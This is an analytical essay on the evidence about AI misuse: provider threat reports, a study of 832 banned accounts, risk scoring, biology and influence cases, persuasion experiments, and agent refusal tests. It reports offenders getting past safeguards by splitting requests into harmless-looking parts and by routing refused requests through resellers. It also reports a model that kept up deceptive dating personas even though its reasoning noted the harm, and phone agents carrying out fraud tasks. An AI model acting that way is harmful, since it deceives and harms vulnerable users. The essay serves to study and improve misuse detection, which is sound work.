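A case usually begins with an automated flag on a conversation or a lead an investigator is already following. Because most flags for rare behaviour are false alarms, a person has to read the material before the company acts. Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people, for example by comparing the network infrastructure they use.

They also try to work out who those people are, a step called attribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and states how confident its investigators are. They had "medium confidence", for instance, that a contractor working for Chinese government clients had run one surveillance operation. Some of the evidence is what users tell the chatbot about themselves, which may be untrue. For example, a team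 building software for attack drones claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify the claim.

The provider then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and may warn other companies or the authorities. The ban doesn't always end the operation. One consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not affect it.

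Finally, the company decides which cases to publish. The number that reaches the public is therefore a product of several terms:

*published cases = misuse on the service × share flagged × share confirmed × share chosen*

If the share of misuse that is flagged rises from 20% to 30% and nothing else changes, the number of published cases rises by half, although misuse has not increased.

### The 832 banned accounts

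Most threat reports describe a few operations at length. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) instead counts what users did across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this during the year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify the user's methods.

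They summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hundreds of attack techniques. The techniques are grouped under 14 tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, from researching a target to causing damage. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

The accounts used Claude for all 14 tactics, but very unevenly. About two thirds (560) developed malware, and 65% tried to make files or code harder to detect. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a breached network. Offenders thus typically used AI to prepare for an attack, and much less often to carry one out.

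That was typical of the offenders Anthropic caught, who may differ from those it missed. A request for malware may be fairly easy to recognise, but the commands for moving around a network can look like an IT administrator's ordinary work. If people get banned for malware, a sample of banned accounts will contain a lot of it. Attackers may also carry out the later stages of an attack with their own tools or another company's model. Guru and colleagues note that several common techniques in real cyberattacks, such as tampering with cloud systems, were scarce in their data.

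The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although many people can share one account through a reseller and one team can hold several accounts. The drone developers had nine accounts, eight of which they used only for ordinary freelance work.

### A score for how worrying an account is

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which adds together how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack on a system with no weaknesses will fail.

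An investigator deciding which accounts to examine first needs a different kind of score. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who experiments with an AI coding tool and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner has no harmful intent, so a multiplied score would be zero even though the exploit is dangerous. The score would also be zero for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

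Because ARiES adds its component scores, accounts with very different prospects can get the same total. Suppose, for simplicity, that each component runs from 0 to 10. An account that scores 9, 9 and 0 and one that scores 6, 6 and 6 both total 18, whereas multiplying would give 0 and 216. ARiES also has no component for the target's defences, which strongly affect whether an attack works. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict success. An account with a score of 60 is more worrying than one with a score of 30, but it is not necessarily twice as likely to hurt anyone.

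One of the study's main findings is that, of all the techniques, lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. Accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of this difference probably comes from the scoring itself, because lateral movement is among the activities that carry the most weight. Confirmed losses by victims would be a better check because they are independent of the score.

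Guru and colleagues did check this for technical skill by removing it from the score, and found that it correlated only weakly with what remained (r = 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). The number of techniques was about as poor a guide (r = 0.27). A suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group differed in having set up Claude to carry out many stages of its attacks without waiting for instructions.

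### Could better detection explain the rise in risk?

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues infer that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase, but they do not estimate by how much.

An equal improvement for every kind of account would not change the percentages. Finding twice as many low-risk accounts and twice as many higher-risk ones leaves the shares as they were. Detection must have improved more for the higher-risk accounts. In terms of odds (the number of higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one):

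*odds in the sample = true odds × (chance that a higher-risk account enters the sample ÷ chance that a low-risk account does)*

The odds that an account in the sample was higher-risk rose from 0.335 ÷ 0.665 = 0.50 to 0.561 ÷ 0.439 = 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. If the true mix of offenders stayed the same all year, higher-risk accounts must have become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That is a big change for six months, though not impossible for a company that was building new detectors. A factor of 1.5 seems easier to believe, and would by itself have raised the higher-risk share from 33.5% to 43%, a little under half of the increase.

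Some evidence suggests that better detection alone doesn't explain the rise in risk ratings. If investigators had become able to see more of what each user did, they should have recorded more techniques per account, but the median was 16 in both halves. The mix of techniques shifted towards work inside breached networks. For example, searching for user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common, while developing tools fell by 12%. These shifts are modest compared with the jump in risk ratings, so something else probably raised the ratings as well.

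One possible explanation is the cut-off. If many accounts were just below medium risk in the first half, a gain of a few points each would have moved many of them into the medium-risk band. Another is that ARiES draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so better classifiers could raise both an account's score and its chance of being in the sample. Claude also improved during the year. A more capable model contributes more to the same request, which would be a real increase in risk even if the offenders had not changed.

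Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by running the same detector and scoring method on the conversations it still has from both halves of the year. Comparisons with later years will be harder because the company has since updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour that this study associated with high scores, so they should now find more of it.

Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of offenders using AI is growing. The percentages can't show this, because the higher-risk share of a sample can rise while the total number of offenders falls.

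### A fraud that looked like ordinary conversation

One of the frauds in Anthropic's September report was much harder to recognise than a request for malware, which an investigator can identify from a single message. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were AI personas whose messages Claude wrote. The rest belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message or video call. Their job was to make the apps seem genuine by doing what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with in-app coins.

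Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. The figures do not show how many of these people paid or how much they lost.

According to Anthropic, no exchange showed the deception or the charging. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that the investigators sampled. The instructions told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. This might have made a careful reader suspicious, but a legitimate role-play product may also tell its characters to stay in role. The decisive fact, that the apps had promised their users real people, appeared nowhere in the conversations.

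In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. Some of these exchanges were with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A test could have caught this failure, because the evidence was in the exchange.

A test that judges one exchange at a time is of little use for detecting the fraud as a whole, however many exchanges it includes. If a message from a fraudulent app is identical to one from an honest app, a grader has to pass both or fail both. The evidence that exposed the studio was outside the individual conversations, in a large set of throwaway accounts and thousands of personas with one owner. A more suitable test would give a monitoring system all the traffic from many customers, some running honest companion apps and some running frauds, and measure how well it told them apart. This would evaluate the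 provider's monitoring rather than the model.

Anthropic describes a similar problem with an Iranian developer of surveillance software. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless. A test of direct requests would have recorded a 90% refusal rate but would not have shown how the user got help. Single-exchange tests are probably a better guide for the many offenders in the 832-account study who asked for malware.

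Romance scammers also use models other than Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes one case study of romance scams and another of an operation its investigators named "Date Bait". The dating-app studio used models from companies other than Anthropic to suggest replies for its paid workers to send and to make profile pictures.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft report

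The companies broadly agree that offenders use AI to do familiar things faster, but they disagree about how much of an attack AI now carries out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described offenders who added AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. The American television station WPTV summed this up in the headline *Evolution, not revolution*. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) likewise found that attackers' objectives had not changed and that a person was typically still involved.

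The more recent reports are more dramatic. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move to "industrial-scale" use. Google's September edition, as reported by CyberInsider, described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. In the title of its November edition, Google says that such activity has crossed "a significant threshold". Microsoft (2026) is more restrained in its annual Digital Defense Report for the year to June, which describes AI agents as only "beginning" to automate more of an attack.

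Some of the difference between the earlier and later reports must reflect real change, because the models became much better at working on their own. The choice of cases also matters, as Anthropic's two publications show. Only 6.5% of the 832 accounts used Claude to move through a breached network, whereas AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations in the September report. The periods overlap by only about four months, so growth could explain part of the contrast, but Anthropic warns that the September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Even in these cases, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, which is fairly close to Microsoft's description in April.

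Readers can easily overlook that warning. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes it in full, but opens with the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers used to have over lone criminals. The four operations it cites as support show that some small groups can now do what once took a large team, but they don't show how many can.

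The companies also see different parts of an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic can read what offenders ask their models to do, but often can't see what the offenders do afterwards. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates breaches for the victims. Mandiant's staff can confirm that an attack succeeded, but they have to infer the use of AI from traces the attacker left. A case that appears in both kinds of record is much stronger evidence than a case that appears in only one.

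For influence operations, which spread propaganda covertly, some of the results are public. OpenAI rates these operations from 1 to 6 for impact, mainly by how far their material spreads beyond the accounts that posted it. Most get a 1 or a 2. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" from a Chinese campaign against American data centres. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian operation rated 5 and an Iranian one rated 4. According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), these were the first high-impact campaigns the company had reported. The Bolivian government had to deny one of the Russian group's fake audio clips, which was about the water supply in La Paz.

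Unlike ARiES, this scale measures something that happened in the world, but it doesn't measure what AI added. The Russian operation worked through a think tank whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know whom they were working for, and OpenAI found that they had produced most of its original content. The operation might have scored a 4 or a 5 with the same staff and no chatbot. OpenAI also gives no rating where it can't see the effects. In an earlier case, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rated the public part of an operation at the low end of 2 and said there was too little evidence to judge its covert activity.

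### Evidence from outside the AI companies

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, who added that threat actors' operations had benefited. University of Cambridge researchers who study underground forums, where criminals trade tools and advice, are more sceptical about how much criminals gain from AI.

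Forum posts have an advantage over threat reports because they include people who found AI disappointing. Someone who tries a chatbot, finds the code useless and goes back to buying ready-made tools is unlikely to appear in a threat report, but may well complain to other criminals. Forums are also biased, because sellers exaggerate what their products can do and state hackers have little reason to discuss their methods with strangers. Posts can also lag behind what criminals are actually doing, which matters when models improve every few months.

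The two kinds of evidence can both be accurate if the gains are concentrated in a few operations. Suppose AI triples what one criminal in twenty can do and makes no difference to the others. The average gain is 10%, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10. Threat reports would mostly cover the criminals who gained, while the forums would mostly reflect those who didn't. The average would be a poor guide to harm if the criminals who gained were also the ones attacking hospitals or governments.

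Incident databases collect news stories and other public reports of harm involving AI, whichever company made the model, so they can include misuse of models that people run on their own computers. But someone has to notice the harm and connect it with AI, which is more likely with a faked video of a politician than with a well-written fraudulent email.

Google DeepMind used news reports in this way for a taxonomy of misuse published in 2024. Its researchers sorted about 200 cases from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that most involved easily available features and little technical skill. Impersonation of real people was especially common. By contrast, 80% of the banned Claude accounts had misused Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. This difference is partly because Claude Code did not exist during the period DeepMind studied, and partly because journalists report on misuse such as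 voice cloning, while investigators who search for cyber offences find programmers.

Statistics on breaches come closest to measuring the damage from cyberattacks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), cites the annual study of breaches by Verizon, a telecommunications company. In the latest study, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Mishcon de Reya sees this as support for Anthropic's findings. The increase is consistent with them, since AI is good at finding and exploiting such vulnerabilities, but serious flaws in a few widely used products could also have caused it. And because the figure is a share of all breaches, it could have risen because attackers were having less success with stolen passwords.

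| Record | How a case gets in | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | The provider detects it and can classify it | What offenders ask a model to do | What happened afterwards |
| Published case studies | Investigators judge it notable | How a whole operation worked | Typical misuse |
| Breach investigations | A victim asks for help | Confirmed damage | AI use that left no trace |
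| Criminal forums | Somebody posts about it | Complaints and failures | Offenders who keep quiet |
| Incident databases | Somebody reports the harm publicly | Visible harm from any company's model | Harm that nobody connected with AI |

### Offenders who never appear

Mishcon de Reya concludes that Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing, because those attackers may use open models or other providers. This seems right, but threat reports don't necessarily understate AI's effect on crime in general, because they also leave out the many criminals who hardly use AI.

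Even when an offender appears in a provider's records, those records may show only part of the offender's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that offenders may use different models at different stages. Adding up the providers' totals would therefore count some operations twice, and an operation that returns under new names could be counted again. One operator whom Anthropic banned in May 2026 regained access within days.

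Providers could estimate part of what they miss by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Take the operations that use both of two services. Suppose the first provider detects 60 of them, the second detects 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second provider has found 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all such operations, its 40 cases imply a total of 200:

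*estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200*

Together, the two providers have detected 88 of the estimated 200 operators. The estimate is probably too low, because both providers tend to catch the same careless operators and miss the same careful ones. It also doesn't cover people who use neither service.

Listing more offenders would not show what AI added to their crimes. In its September report, Anthropic tries to assess this uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an offender caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. It has no control group of similar criminals who didn't use AI, so investigators compare what offenders did with what they believe the same people could have done without AI. They judge, for example, that campaigns run by single operators would have needed many skilled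 people a year earlier.

Experienced investigators may be good at such judgements, but the experts who forecast the results of Active Site's trial greatly overestimated what novices could do, with or without AI. Heavy use of a model is not evidence of success. A group in Yemen used Claude for months to work on guided rockets, but its test firing appears to have failed.

### Why companies publish cases instead of rates

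Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms, and that governments and civil society will see more clearly how threats develop. These aims largely explain the form of the reports. A company defending its network wants to know which domains and malware a group uses, and Anthropic's case studies list many of them. An estimate that 0.01% of accounts are malicious would not help that company, though a risk modeller needs such estimates. Publishing detection rates could also show offenders which kinds of misuse usually go unnoticed.

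Companies also have a commercial interest in the misuse they report. On the day it released its November threat report, Google published a shorter page, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which described the shift to autonomous attacks and advertised Google's own defence product. OpenAI's June report covered campaigns against OpenAI itself, one of which had accused it of leaking users' data. OpenAI called the accusation entirely false and may well be right, but it had an obvious interest in the matter it was investigating.

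The reports include findings that reflect badly on the companies that write them. Anthropic admits that Claude helped one Chinese police or security user across many sessions without any safeguard intervening, and that its safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance software from two Iranian units. Its reassuring statements are harder to evaluate. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of a rival copying a model's abilities. This may be because of strong safeguards, as the company suggests, but Mythos is also not open to the general public, and the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

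## Do misuse tests assume the right people and the right harms?

Anyone who designs a misuse test has to decide who the attacker is, what harm that person wants to do and where AI would help. Threat reports are a check on those decisions because they describe people the designers didn't choose. In biology, political influence and hacking, the people in these reports often differ from the people in the tests, which makes the tests too alarming in some ways and too reassuring in others.

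### Scientists where the filters expected novices

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research, which the company believes are the first evidence of this kind that a private company has published. The researchers in these cases met safeguards shaped by Anthropic's earlier tests. In those tests, 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so Anthropic aimed its filters mostly at novices who might try to recreate known biological weapons. Anthropic can no longer say that its current models are well below that level, and it released Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on a wide range of biology.

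The people in the five cases were working scientists, most with links to state institutions or state funding. They were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they reached Claude through resellers or other disguised connections. Their research was dual-use, meaning the same results could help someone make a medicine or a weapon.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
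| A mosquito-borne virus, for work planned at a military institute | Blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit the group's write-ups |
| Bird flu | Blocked the work on stronger models, which left the researcher with the weakest ones |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms, mainly for new painkillers and other medicines | Let most of the work through, by design |
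| Toxins, for a national research programme | Let most of the work through, by design |

The filters worked largely as their designers intended. The grant application in the third case proposed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The venom and toxin projects dealt with new compounds, while the filters are meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These filters would have scored well on a test made up of novices' questions about known weapons, because the test and the filters would be designed around the same kind of attacker.

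Blocking a request also did not always stop the attempt. The reseller in the first case changed its service to send requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. A provider can measure its refusal rate accurately without knowing how many of the people it refused got help elsewhere.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries because identifying them could put them at risk. It banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, so those bans are not findings of weapons work. The published evidence does not confirm malicious misuse in any of the five cases. But an innocent explanation from a researcher would not rule out weapons work either. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic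 science or defence.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel treats Anthropic's report as "clear evidence" that some people will try to misuse AI. The report supports this for hackers and fraudsters, but on biology Stiefel goes further than Anthropic does. He is also encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts. But in the smallpox-family case, Claude had already written the application, and the operator of the first reseller was back within days of being banned.

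Anthropic concludes that controlled tests provide "only ambiguous evidence" of dangerous biological use. A test can show that a model is able to help with a task, but not that anyone would use the help to build a weapon. The five cases show who wanted help and what they asked for, but without a comparison group they can't show how much difference the help made. Anthropic's investigators judged that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help, a judgement that is consistent with the test results for the weak models involved.

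The five cases are also a selection. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access controls, not that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. It proposes offering the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Existing tests of filters check whether cleverly worded questions get through, so they would be little use for evaluating this scheme, whose weak point would be false or misleading applications.

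### Help for experts or help for novices

Most uplift trials recruit people with little training, as Active Site did for the laboratory trial that found no significant difference in completing the core tasks. Critics argue that help for experts matters more and arrives sooner. An expert knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they benefit from a better model as soon as it comes out. If companies wait to act until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have been getting dangerous help for years. Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

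The reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they could. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. For each group, the formula for added harm becomes:

*added successes = people who would try × success rate without AI × (uplift − 1)*

If uplift is the same for both groups, novices account for more of the added harm unless an expert is at least 1,500 times as likely to succeed (300 ÷ 0.2). A gap that large may be realistic for something as difficult as a biological weapon. If a novice's chance is 1 in 100,000 and an expert's is 1 in 50, the expert is 2,000 times as likely to succeed. An uplift of 2 would then add 0.003 successes among the novices and 0.004 among the experts. Both success rates are invented, and a small change to either could change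 which group accounts for more of the added harm.

The calculation also assumes that attackers act alone and that experts are as unlikely as anyone else to want to attack. A state that wants a weapon can hire scientists, as the Soviet Union did, and needn't tell them what the work is for, so it doesn't matter how many people with doctorates are murderous. Most of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases had links to a state, so the numerical argument for novices is weakest for the kind of user Anthropic found.

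But experts may gain less from AI, because they have less room to improve and may have colleagues to ask. Someone who already succeeds 80% of the time can't have an uplift above 1.25, since their success rate can't exceed 100%. The argument about timing is harder to dismiss, because a trial with experts could give an earlier warning even if novices turn out to be the greater danger.

Such a trial would have to account for large differences between experts, such as those between a researcher three years out of a doctorate and the head of a laboratory. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Researchers then compare each person's two results. The drawback is that people learn from the first task, and those who use AI first will still know what it taught them when they do the second task without it.

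### Persuasion when the audience is paid

Tests of political persuasion depend on an audience that has agreed to listen. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. They had to complete two exchanges to be paid, but on average they completed seven, which took about nine minutes.

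A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than the seven other strategies tested, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

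More recent experiments make AI look very persuasive compared with humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared it with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who included four world champions. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recruited 12,988 people through Prolific and had some talk to a chatbot while others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. These designs are good for finding out who is more persuasive, but they can't show how many voters would choose to spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot about immigration.

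A campaign's effect depends on that number as well as on the conversation:

*average shift = share of people who have the conversation × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts*

If a conversation shifts people's views by 9 points and 40% of that shift lasts for a month, the average view a month later differs by 3.6 points if everyone has the conversation. If one person in a hundred has it, the difference is 0.036 points. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to sustain such conversations outside a survey a "critical bottleneck".

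Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that willingness. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation, while the others used an unmodified version. At the end, some of the second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

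Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views are spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a ballot proposal, the covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Velez and colleagues stress that openings for persuasion are rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never encountered the subject. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, when only a third had encountered the subject, they added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

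Rarity explains less of the gap than one might expect, though. Being assigned to the covert version raised the share of people who met at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people whom the message reached:

*0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07*

This is still only about a fifth of 0.36. The tenfold gap therefore comes from people the message missed (roughly a factor of 2) and its weaker effect on those it reached (roughly a factor of 5). A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open one, and some people had read those words weeks before the final survey. A company could make its chatbot argue for longer, but users might notice. Participants rated even the restrained version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

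The experiment is closer to real use than a survey, but it isn't a campaign. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. Who takes part also matters. In single open conversations with people recruited through Prolific, Velez and colleagues found effects of 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model, well above the 0.36 among users of their own chatbot.

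### What influence operations used AI for

Real influence operations have to find an audience before they can persuade it, and most of those in Anthropic's September report failed to find one. The company rated eight of its nine influence cases on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of spread that OpenAI also uses. It placed one in the lowest category, three in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth. A French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

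The operation in the fourth category broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic that was already on the air, so its audience came from the station, not the model. Anthropic did not rate its case on Russian state media, where staff used Claude as a kind of sub-editor, but those outlets also had their own readers and viewers.

The ratings are limited evidence about persuasion. Anthropic detected and stopped some operations before they could build a following, which partly explains the low reach. The scale also measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind, so an operation in the fourth category could have persuaded fewer people than one in the second.

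Some of the operators used Claude to write employment contracts that required political loyalty, score staff, sort millions of voter records by constituency and ghost-write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. Others used it to remove any sign that a story came from a government. Experiments that measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion don't cover these uses, which made up much of the work the operators gave Claude. A campaign could do harm through a forged document or a smear that frightens one official, even if it never changes public opinion.

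One operation did resemble the experiments. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group copied a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then had Claude hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved. They had a reason to trust the person they thought they were talking to, whereas people in a survey are talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. The experiments probably overstate how much AI can influence a whole electorate, but they may understate how much it can influence a small group when it is used to impersonate someone they know.

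### Hacking puzzles and real break-ins

Controlled tests of hacking usually take one of two forms. In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the model has to find text that the designers have hidden behind a deliberate weakness in a program. In a simulated network, it has to get through a series of linked computers to reach a goal such as a protected file, and testers count how many steps it completes. Both have definite answers, so testers can repeat them with each new model to compare its skill with the last one's.

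The attacks in Anthropic's records involved much more than solving technical puzzles. Among the 832 banned accounts, preparation such as writing malware was far more common than moving through a breached network. In the September cases, operators used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. None of the attacks relied on a technique that was new to defenders. Anthropic argues that AI has mainly reduced the labour attacks require, because it does work that used to need a team.

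Much of that work is ordinary programming and office work. One French-speaking activist, working alone, built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of leaked personal data, so that anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. This is a routine job for a software developer, and a model could fail every hacking puzzle and still be good at it. A test of general programming might be a better guide to this kind of harm than a test of hacking.

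Puzzles also fix the target, whereas a criminal can look for an easy one. If a model can break into any given company only 2% of the time, someone who tries 50 companies has a 64% chance of getting into at least one:

*1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64*

This assumes the attempts are independent. If all the companies had the same defences, failing at one would make failure at the next more likely. But a score of 2% on a single simulated network shouldn't reassure anyone about a criminal who doesn't care which company they rob. The activist with the search engine targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

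Tests that reward a model for working alone can also mislead about severity. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are separate, and several of the most serious breaches in its report came from operations that a person directed at every step. Autonomy lets one operator attack more victims at once, but the severity of each attack depends more on whose data it is and what the attacker does with it.

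Other features of these tests make models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. A test puzzle is built to have a solution, while a real system may have no weakness that the attacker can find. A simulated network may have no security staff watching, so a model can make easily detected mistakes without anyone shutting it out. Real attackers do fail, as when one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model without success. Such failures are probably much more common than threat reports suggest, since companies have less reason to write about them.

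Field records can add to the list of harms that developers test for. Anthropic's September report was the first in which it described customers developing conventional weapons, such as guided rockets and armed drones. Alongside the report, the company introduced tests of how well models can locate people from scraps of information or engineer a drone to hit a moving target. It found that models were making steady progress on these simulated tasks. In some of the report's six cases, the customers already had expertise and hardware, so here too a test with novices would have missed them.

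### Recognising a harmful task and refusing it

The form of a test can change the result even when the test assumes the right attacker and the right harm. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, studied agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen and tapping or typing. They started with 144 tasks based on violations that authorities and news media had reported, such as fraud, harassment and fake reviews, and expanded them to 1,381 tasks across 27 commercial apps.

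The researchers gave models the same 144 tasks in two ways. In one, they asked the model whether the task was harmful and why. In the other, they told the model to do the task, showing it screenshots from a successful run one at a time and asking for the next action.

| Model | Judged the task harmful when asked | Refused when told to do it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 2.8% |
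| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 8.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0% |

Asking whether something is harmful might prompt a model to answer yes. This may have slightly affected Seed-2.0-Pro, which also called 15% of harmless tasks harmful. But this effect can't explain the results for the three small models at the bottom of the table, which called none of 144 harmless tasks harmful and still refused nothing.

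Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation inside two of the small models. Some internal units were more active for harmful questions than for harmless ones, but much less active when the model had to carry out a harmful task than when it had to judge one. When the researchers raised these units' activity, GUI-Owl refused about 65% of the harmful tasks, and its success on harmless ones fell by about 3 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when acting.

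GPT-5.4's measured refusal rate depended on how much of the task it got to do. It refused 38% of the time when it was shown only the phone's home screen, and 76% of the time on a real phone, where it could work through the whole task. The live test had only 50 tasks, but the difference is too large to be chance. Depending on the test format, a tester could report that the model recognises nearly all misuse, refuses about three quarters of it, or refuses little more than a third.

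The wording of the task mattered too. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks at the home screen but only 1.4% of fraud tasks, probably because insults are easier to recognise than fraudulent messages, which can look like ordinary ones. The dating-app studio benefited from the same weakness. A safety test made up mainly of openly abusive requests will overstate how often a model refuses people after money.

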